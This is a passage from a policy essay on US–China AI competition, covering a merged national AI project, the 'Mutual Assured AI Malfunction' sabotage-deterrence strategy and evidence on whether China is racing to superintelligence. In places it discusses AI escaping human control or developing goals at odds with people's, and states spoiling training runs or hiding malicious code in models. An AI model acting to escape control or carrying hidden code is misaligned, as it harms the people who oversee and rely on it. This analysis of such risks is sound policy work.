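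The racers also reply that China will negotiate only with a country that is ahead. A lead does help, because it gives the United States something to offer in return for Chinese restraint, but China has other reasons to negotiate. The United States and its allies could withhold or supply chipmaking equipment even if Chinese models were just as good, and China has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls. A very large lead would also make American promises harder to trust. The most useful lead for bargaining is one that China wants to stop from growing but still thinks it could close.

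### Merger, supervision or alliance

People who want the government to do more may have in mind a single merged project, several companies under close supervision, or an alliance that coordinates research and chip supplies.

| Design | Effect on the lead | Security against theft | Risk of abuse at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged project | A one-time gain from combining chips and staff, but less competition | Fewer places to guard, but one breach could expose everything | Highest, because one chain of command controls the best AI |
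| Several supervised companies | Keeps competition but divides the chips | Depends on the least careful company | Lower, if companies and regulators stay independent |
| Allied coalition | Strongest hold on chip supplies, but slower decisions | More governments and sites to protect | Lower, if allies can withhold something the leader needs |

Merging three companies with equal numbers of chips would give the project three times as many as any of them had. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Aschenbrenner assumes, tripling the chips would be worth roughly six months of progress. That would add substantially to a seven-month lead, but it would be a one-time gain, and moving staff, settling ownership and building a secure site could use up much of those six months. Customers would also lose the use of any chips the project took from them.

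A merger has a clearer advantage in preventing theft. If each of three companies independently had a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 per cent. A single project with equally good security would face a 10 per cent chance, though a thief would get more from it. Katzke and Futerman add that a single site would be easier to destroy. The project would also still need protection from its own AI and leaders, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists seven safeguards for a government that takes direct control.

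An alliance has the best means of slowing China. Advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come largely from the Netherlands. Chinese companies make only about 1 per cent of the lithography tools that China needs, according to an estimate the USCC cites. But allies also bring their own security failures. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British mission. Allies would be a real check on abuse of power only if they could stop the work, for instance by withholding chips or holding part of the authority to run the AI, because an American president could ignore an advisory council.

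Keeping several separate companies under much stricter security, while allies jointly control chip supplies, seems the best choice for now. Merging the companies would extend the US lead by months at most, and a government with sole control of the best AI might never give it up. The secure data centre proposed by the Harrises is still worth starting, because it would take years to build and separate companies could use it. Each company would need its own staff and locked systems there. Otherwise, the government would create a single point of failure before deciding whether to merge the companies' work.

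## Would rivals sabotage the leader, and would the threat keep the peace?

A country that falls behind in AI can try to sabotage the leader's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed a strategy based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating them with AI, and that a state that expects this will be less likely to seek such dominance.

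Hacking and covert sabotage are plausible. It is much harder to believe that China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres, and hacking alone probably wouldn't persuade a determined leader to stop.

### A strategy in three parts

Deterrence through MAIM is the best-known of the strategy's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. The third, competitiveness, covers more ordinary sources of national strength, such as making AI chips at home in case China attacks Taiwan.

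Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expected China to steal the work or attack it, while the project's supporters assumed China would let the United States finish. Katzke and Futerman had the same worry and concluded that the two countries should agree to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the danger of attack could itself restrain both sides, with or without a treaty, and called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

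A state that wanted to stop a rival would escalate in steps:

1. Its spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. If that fails, the state attacks more openly, for instance by hacking the cooling systems or power plants that data centres depend on.
4. It strikes the data centres with missiles or drones.
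5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that states would behave roughly like this anyway, and recommended that governments reduce the danger by telling each other what would trigger sabotage, allowing inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

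### When would an attack be worth it?

Take China as the country that is behind. Let *p* be the chance, as Chinese leaders see it, that the United States will use superintelligence to dominate China if they leave American research alone, and let *q* be the chance if they sabotage it. *V* is what they would lose under American domination. *C* is the expected cost of retaliation, meaning the chance that the United States retaliates multiplied by the damage it would do. An attack is worth it if

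(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*

The table sets *V* at 100. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What China might do | *p* | *q* | Benefit | *C* | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack a few large data centres | 40% | 30% | 10 | 20% × 30 = 6 | Yes |
| Hack a dispersed project with good backups | 40% | 36% | 4 | 20% × 30 = 6 | No |
| Bomb data centres before an intelligence explosion | 40% | 10% | 30 | 50% × 80 = 40 | No |
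| Bomb data centres after clear signs of one | 90% | 30% | 60 | 50% × 80 = 40 | Yes |

Good backups are enough to make the hacking pointless. The bombing goes from a bad idea to a good one because Chinese leaders have become much more afraid of what will happen if they wait, even though it has the same downsides and is less effective.

Whether China would have good reason to attack depends mostly on *V*. If nuclear weapons would still protect China, as James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, *V* might be 20, and China would have no good reason to attack in any of the four cases.

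Theft could also make sabotage unnecessary. Suppose China could steal the weights of each new American model, and that this cut *p* to 5 per cent. Hacking the data centres could then bring a benefit of 5 at most, which is less than its cost, so China would do better to leave them running and copy what they produce. (This might not work if China had too few chips to make good use of the stolen models.)

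In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives a personal estimate of how likely each is. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, there is a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If it caused that delay, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney multiplies these to get about 25 per cent and describes the result as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the first two estimates alone give a 42 per cent chance of that delay, and 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

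### Can a rival see what is happening?

Chinese leaders would have to estimate *p* from intelligence reports. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they could easily get it wrong. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much and leaves no visible sign. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them.

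Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or that they might miss a real breakthrough. Each government would also have a reason to spread false reports that its own research was going badly, so that rivals would not think it worth sabotaging.

In the best measurement of an AI company so far, METR's staff had Anthropic's help and still thought the company's true speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3x to 3x. A foreign spy would be unlikely to get a more reliable estimate.

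Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. But a government that has prepared an attack and promised to carry it out is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that has done neither.

Their remedy is inspection, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted visits to data centres. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses some line, but it needs the inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed it. To get them, it could instead threaten something easier to find, such as a port or a power grid, but that would be blackmail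 and carry a much higher risk of war.

### Where is the line?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, does name one activity that should trigger sabotage, an "intelligence recursion". This is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement, rather than helping human researchers. Abecassis objects that a state that waits for this will have almost no margin for error. A rival could also approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack.

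If the share of Google's code changes that need a person's help fell from 88 per cent to 60, then 30, then 5, it wouldn't be obvious when China should attack. Setting the threshold for an attack earlier, at the ability to do AI research, wouldn't help much, because training a model to program well for customers will probably also make it better at AI research.

The vagueness is a problem for the leader too. If American officials don't know what would make China think an attack is worthwhile, they can't stop just short of provoking one.

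Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger retaliation. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia can't be sure which incursions would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian jet, but that this uncertainty still restrains Russia.

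In both examples, though, a government orders a particular act and the victim notices it. AI research advances a little every week inside private companies, and China could be unsure whether the thing it fears has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would be useless. They expect continual talks to make the limits clearer, and if talks fail, they think small acts of sabotage could serve as warnings. An open cyberattack could do that, but covert sabotage would be a poor warning, because if it worked as intended, the victim might take it for a software bug.

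### Can sabotage stop the work?

Within weeks of the proposal, RAND published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later summarised its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One was that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

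Hacking has its own limits. Abecassis points out that developers watch training runs closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good version. The Stuxnet computer worm, used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Different companies run different AI hardware, and operators can protect much of it from an attack by switching off the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

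The case for sabotage is that AI development is unusually exposed at the moment. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too big and hot to put underground easily, that most companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the leader could otherwise spend on research. Delaney suggests that China might also hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim that it had. If the Pentagon then refused to trust the model with weapons, *q* would fall without any damage to a data centre.

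Abecassis thinks delay is too weak a threat when world domination is at stake. But a delay can help the country in second place a lot. If the United States is seven months ahead of China and Chinese sabotage delays it by six, its lead shrinks to one month. The United States would presumably retaliate, though, and if it delayed China by six months too, its lead would return to seven. Both countries would then have six more months before superintelligence, which would matter mainly to people who worry about controlling it.

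MAIM also conflicts with nonproliferation, another part of the same strategy. Nonproliferation requires companies to protect their model weights from terrorists, but MAIM works better if Chinese spies can get in. Delaney accepts that supporters of MAIM might therefore not want companies to reach the highest level of security. It is hard to see how a company could keep out criminals while deliberately leaving itself open to a superpower, or why an American president would ask it to. Some of MAIM's critics instead want to make AI infrastructure more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

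### Is there time to act?

As the leader approaches superintelligence, *p* rises, but so does *q*, because there is less left to sabotage. Once the leader has finished, both could be close to 100 per cent and an attack would achieve nothing. Rehman and colleagues warned that a country that reached superintelligence first could also prevent its rival from attacking. A state that intends to sabotage the leader therefore has to act while its evidence is still weak. Arnold describes how each side could end up attacking early because it expects the other to do the same.

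Abecassis cites people who think an intelligence explosion might be over too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasters expect it to take months or years, which they consider plenty of time. The roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic gives their view some support, since rivals have had at least some warning. But escalating step by step also takes time. If Chinese leaders gave covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and the threat of missiles two months each to work, they would need half a year, plus the time it took to convince them of the danger.

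Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. He expects it to come from many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before many of its discoveries become useful. Rivals would then have plenty of time to attack but little reason to, because no single step would let one country dominate the other. Wildeford and Delaney also question the leap in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, partly because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

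The logic of MAIM works best between these extremes, when the explosion is fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slow enough for its rival to notice. The explosion may well fall in that range, but a strategy for keeping the peace ought to work outside it too.

### Would the leader back down?

Even if China would attack, the threat keeps the peace only if the United States stops its AI programme before China carries it out, and Rehman and colleagues saw little reason for the United States to stop. They argued that a country loses about as much by halting its own programme as by being attacked, because it loses the programme either way. In the first row of the table, the United States still has a 30 per cent chance of success if it carries on while China hacks it, and none if it stops.

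American leaders would therefore have to fear something worse than losing the programme. Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to harm it even if it succeeds. Since sabotage can't guarantee failure, he expects MAIM to shift towards punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. But those threats would be the hardest to believe, because they would be the most dangerous for China to carry out.

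The United States could make them harder still by promising severe retaliation. If Chinese leaders thought the chance of retaliation for hacking was 50 per cent instead of 20, *C* would rise from 6 to 15, and hacking would no longer be worth it. If they didn't believe the promise, they would attack anyway. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

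Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country determined to race might not stop, but argue that sabotage would still slow it down, force it to spend money on protection, and leave no doubt about its intentions if it refused to negotiate. They also reject RAND's description of these threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see a rival that sabotages a country trying to dominate everyone else as defending itself against an aggressor.

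A Chinese general might find that convincing, but Americans would be more likely to see an unprovoked attack on a company whose models they use at work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change as people understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but attitudes would have to change in both countries before a crisis. Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks this way yet.

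### Sabotage as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also uses game theory but leaves out sabotage. In its model, two countries with the same information simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up and take less care, and exactly one of them gets it. If coming first is worth more than the added risk, both tend to speed up. If the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Assuming that only one country gets AGI makes coming first look more valuable than it might be if the other country got it seven months later.

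*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does, so both choose it.

For example, suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both choose sabotage. If only one sabotages the other, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country then does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages.

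Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps people cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round. Repetition may not help here because future punishment matters less if a breakthrough might end the contest.

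Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when the countries face growing dangers from AI itself, such as misuse or loss of control. In the invented example, suppose each country that chooses sabotage adds to these dangers, perhaps because its victim skips safety tests to make up for lost time, and that this lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Sabotaging a hostile rival yields −3, compared with −2 for holding back. In this example, cooperation is better in both cases as long as each country's sabotage lowers both payoffs by more than 1.

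This brings Root's model closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. Inspections that reassure both sides may be enough to sustain an agreement in a trust dilemma. But in Root's starting game, even a government that completely trusted its rival would gain by sabotaging it, so an agreement would also need penalties.

### Weapons that already exist

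The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat of a first strike. A country with a secure nuclear force can wait because it will still be able to retaliate later, but one that relies on sabotage may lose its chance if it waits.

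Nuclear powers also threaten each other with weapons that already exist, some of them in silos that satellites can photograph. Satellite photographs can't show how good an unreleased model is at AI research, let alone what its successor will be able to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja say critics have taken the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction too seriously. They say they meant it as a teaching aid, and that a better parallel is the American effort to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Sabotage of that kind doesn't require retaliation, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They add that MAIM has to last only for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable.

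Iran is a closer parallel, but it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so *C* was far lower than it would be for an attack on China or the United States.

Abecassis would move the line to something states can observe, such as the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier limits if inspections and the threat of sabotage back them up. An attack on a data centre that broke an agreed limit would be easier to justify than one based on a guess about secret research, and the owner would know in advance how to avoid it. But a limit on chips would also hold back AI for medicine and ordinary business, and governments would have to accept that before anyone could prove an intelligence explosion was coming.

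## Is China in the same race, and has talk of a race helped to create it?

Americans who want a national project generally assume that China is also trying to reach superintelligence first. China's government wants to lead the world in AI, and some Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI. But there is little public evidence that Chinese leaders are rushing towards superintelligence because they think it would let them dominate other countries. When they and the Communist Party's press began discussing such systems more openly in 2026, they mostly talked about the danger of losing control of them.

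Whether China is in the same race depends on what the race is for. In Aschenbrenner's version, a government hurries because it expects AI to take over AI research and believes that whoever gets there first will gain a decisive advantage. But a government can also spend heavily on AI to make its factories more productive or to stop depending on foreign technology.

### The case that Beijing wants AGI

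The fullest case that AGI is a goal of the Chinese state is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation that follows China. The paper starts with China's national AI plan of 2017, which listed general AI models and theory among its research aims. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a key means of taking the initiative in global technological competition.

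Two years later, the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city promised to explore new paths to AGI, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced its own AGI programme. That month Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. In August China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

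Many observers read AI+ as a sign that China cares more about applications than AGI. Johnson replies that the two goals reinforce each other, because applications bring in money and political support while research keeps the technology improving. This is a good reply, since American companies also sell their current models to fund the development of new ones.

But Johnson's larger claims depend on reading AGI into documents that don't mention it. He accepts that Xi didn't use the term in 2018, but says Xi's plan presupposed AGI. He calls Xi's 2025 remarks a tacit endorsement. He concludes from the software agents, smart devices and scientific models in AI+ that the State Council had in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

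Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that answers many kinds of questions. One of Johnson's examples is a competition in Anhui province for innovative applications of "general" AI, which attracted more than 300 teams. Some winners could get large subsidies if they set up their projects in the province. This looks more like ordinary industrial policy than an effort to build a decisive weapon.

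Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state were funding work on AGI four years before *Situational Awareness* came out. But he quotes no official who expects AI to take over AI research, or who thinks the first country to reach AGI could disarm the rest.

### Competing to use AI

Yu Xiaohui, who runs a government research institute for information technology, takes a very different view of AI competition in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, a May 2026 article in the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*. Yu (2026) describes AI as moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". Yu's evidence is that developers of the best models now release new versions every few weeks instead of every few months, although "self-evolution" sounds like an intelligence explosion.

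Yu concludes that leading Chinese teams can often catch up on a key technology within one or two of these cycles. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected rapid progress to put the leader out of reach. An official who accepted Yu's conclusion would have little reason to panic about being some months behind.

In June 2026, *红旗文稿*, a magazine that appears on *Qiushi*'s website, ran a similar essay by Yang Jianlei, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*. Yang calls AI a tool of production and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang thinks competition is shifting from the size of models to their practical use, and that China should do well at this because it has plenty of electricity and millions of manufacturers that could put AI to work. Yang admits that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the best training chips, and wants it to develop AI in a way that relies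 less on adding chips and power.

China's purchases are better evidence than these essays, because a government with a secret crash programme might publish the same ones. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips Nvidia is allowed to sell there, while it tried to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind.

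China's small number of H200 orders is hard to reconcile with an all-out sprint. If Chinese leaders expected the contest to end within two years, they should want every good chip they could get and worry about dependence later. Passing up H200s makes more sense if they expect to compete for decades. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict that same week. Bessent was also defending the administration's chip policy and had an interest in making China look weak.

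### What Chinese companies say

Chinese executives are more ambitious in public than Chinese officials. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said it was notable that Alibaba had set such a grandiose goal, "but in reality, they're selling cloud services", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025).

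By November 2026 some Chinese companies were talking specifically about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, which develops large models, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both statements appear in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post about how people in China discuss an intelligence explosion. Its author has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

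These statements describe ambitions rather than achievements, and a "self-training" model might still need people to choose its goals and check its work. But they matter more than Wu's because they concern the automation of AI research. If Zhipu or Tencent automated that research, China could end up in Aschenbrenner's race without its leaders deciding to enter.

### *AI 2027* without China

Many Chinese readers got a version of *AI 2027* with the geopolitics removed. Within about a day of the scenario's release in April 2025, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published a summary, which also ran on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. The summary's timeline kept the automation of programming and the arrival of superintelligence, but left out Chinese spying, the race with the United States and everything else about China. A subtitled excerpt from a podcast interview about the scenario,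 posted on the video site Bilibili, also stopped before the discussion of racing China.

These cuts are weak evidence of what the government thinks, because an editor could have made them to avoid trouble without being told to. The original website remained available in China, even though it describes a Chinese AI betraying the Party. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a discussion of the scenario drew more than 155,000 views. Several people there complained that it treated China as the villain, and some suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy.

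Later coverage discussed competition more openly. In August 2026, the Sina Finance column *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026) summarised *Situational Awareness* for Chinese readers and kept both the contest between states and the intelligence explosion. So the American argument was circulating openly in China, though a column on a finance site doesn't show that any official had accepted it.

### Xi's warning

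In January 2026 the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Xi mentioned "loss of control" at a Politburo session that month, when discussing future technologies in general.

In July he gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and used the phrase about AI itself. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' responses, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of the risk specifically in relation to AI. Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He wanted new laws, systems for monitoring technical risks, and emergency plans.

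Arcesati thinks Xi may not have been worried about the same thing as Western safety researchers. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which can mean that it obeys its users, that hackers can't get into it, or that it relies on Chinese technology and follows the Party's political line. In an essay in the Party's top theoretical journal the day before the speech, the term also seemed to cover preserving human judgement and power. But Xi distinguished between risks that come from AI itself and risks that come from how people use it, which could mean he was worried about flaws in the models.

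Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, noticed that Xi gave safety more prominence than Chinese leaders usually do. Lu suggests that Chinese officials saw little need to worry about the dangers of advanced models while Chinese companies were far behind, and that safety matters more to them now that those companies have nearly caught up. Emphasizing safety also helps China present itself to other countries as a responsible leader. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, pointed out that Xi remained committed to open-source AI. He would probably not encourage companies to give away their model weights if he thought those weights could soon decide the balance of power.

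In September, after a week of warnings in Silicon Valley that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke thinks China's leaders worry more about people using AI to tear society apart.

### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November *Qiushi* went considerably further. As jacquesthibs recounts, it published an article warning that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language about such a risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese publication. (Some Chinese readers take the term it used, 智能爆发, more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".)

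*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and its editors wouldn't print such a warning if they thought the leadership would object. The article is therefore good evidence that Party writers can now say this openly, but much weaker evidence that the government has adopted the idea. Besides Xi's speeches, *Qiushi* publishes articles by officials and scholars, which carry less weight. Yu's article in the same journal six months earlier listed the dangers as leaked data, manipulated software agents and lost jobs.

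The November article doesn't call for slowing down, either. The warning would be better evidence of Chinese policy if Xi repeated it or if regulators made companies test how much AI research their models can do.

The article also presents the intelligence explosion as a threat to everybody rather than a prize for the country that gets there first. If Chinese leaders share that fear, they have a reason to cooperate with the United States, but they might also decide that a technology this powerful is too dangerous to leave to Americans. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could escape human control, and he still wants the United States to build it first.

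### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a channel for serious AI incidents. Both announced the agreement and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House said that the United States and China had created a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and would hold the next exchange by November, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that both sides would use this term, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI, and may or may not cover machines far smarter than people.

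Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That would probably cover an AI agent that breaks into a power grid, but it might not cover a company's discovery that its model can do most of the company's research, which is what a rival would most want to know about.

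Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would need inspections and shared rules, which sound much like the global governance he ruled out.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments' accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

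Bessent first said the second agreement was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then spoke of "major military actions", and finally said that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. The last version would allow drones to choose their own targets once a general had ordered an attack, but the first would not. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had already agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement adds something only if it covers other weapons.

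China's account of the meeting is much less detailed. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks, and should make sure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the leaders, and does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

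Bessent may still be right despite the omission, because Xinhua summarised an hour-long meeting in a few hundred words, mostly about what Xi said. But without a shared text, neither country can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and Chinese commanders have no published promise to follow.

Neither leader treated the talks as an end to the competition. Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting, on the day the *Qiushi* article came out. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise kept building missiles for another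 quarter of a century after setting up a hotline in 1963.

### The charge that race talk is dangerous

Some critics think Americans who warn of a race are helping to start one. Gideon Futerman made this argument in *Against Aschenbrenner* in the summer of 2024, before co-writing *The Manhattan Trap*. He was warning about securitisation, which means treating an issue as a threat to the nation's survival.

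Futerman drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that great powers often fail to deal with dangers that threaten everyone, and that they tend to fail when each government sees the danger as a matter of its own national security. After 1945, for example, many scientists and officials described the atomic bomb as a threat to all humanity. But American leaders soon worried most about a Soviet bomb, and Soviet leaders about the American one, so the two governments couldn't agree to put the technology under international control.

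Futerman thought *Situational Awareness* was pushing AI down the same path by presenting a danger to humanity as a contest with China. Once officials think this way, they see secrecy as responsible, a treaty as naive and safety as something that slows the country down.

In *The most dangerous fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of China racing the United States to superintelligence. He thought Americans were using the idea of such a race to justify faster development and weaker regulation, and that the race could become real if China's leaders started to believe in it. In 2018, he and Stephen Cave had warned that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if nobody was racing.

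### How talk could start a race

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how this might work. Suppose again that mutual restraint is worth 10, a race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 9, China should hold back only when its leaders put the chance of American restraint, *p*, above one half.

If they think *p* is 60 per cent, restraint is slightly better, at 6 against 5.8. If an American commission then calls for a Manhattan Project and *p* falls to 40 per cent, racing becomes slightly better, at 4.2 against 4. China starts a crash programme, which the commission can cite as evidence that it was right.

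American warnings about a decisive advantage could do even more damage. If these warnings convince Chinese leaders that a country that holds back alone will be at the winner's mercy, the value they assign to holding back alone might fall from 0 to −10. They would then need to be about 92 per cent sure of American restraint before holding back themselves. That would make an agreement much harder to reach, even if they trusted the United States as much as before.

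If Chinese leaders would rather win alone than have both sides hold back, they will race whatever Americans say. People who want a race tend to assume that this is China's position, while their critics assume it would prefer mutual restraint. One critic, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that it is a great misunderstanding to think China would keep going and win if the United States slowed down. He may be right, but nobody can be sure until the United States tries slowing down.

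### The rivalry came first

The obvious reply to the critics is that the United States and China were rivals in AI long before Aschenbrenner published his argument. China released its national AI plan in 2017 and the United States imposed chip controls in 2022, and neither policy depended on a theory about superintelligence.

This shows that the essays didn't create the rivalry. The critics make a narrower claim, that race talk is changing what the two countries compete for, from better weapons and richer economies to a superintelligence that one of them would use to dominate the other. The best American evidence for this is the USCC's call for a Manhattan Project, which came five months after the essays.

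But securitisation works only if the audience accepts it, and so far the American government has accepted only part of the argument. Officials have treated hacking and code-breaking as emergencies, but not the prospect of China reaching superintelligence first.

On the public evidence, American chip controls seem to have shaped China's AI policy more than American predictions about superintelligence have, and they have pushed it towards self-sufficiency. In an essay in *红旗文稿*, Yang argues that outside pressure and blocked supplies can drive China to develop its own technology, but doesn't cite those predictions as a reason to hurry.

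### Telling a forecast from a self-fulfilling prophecy

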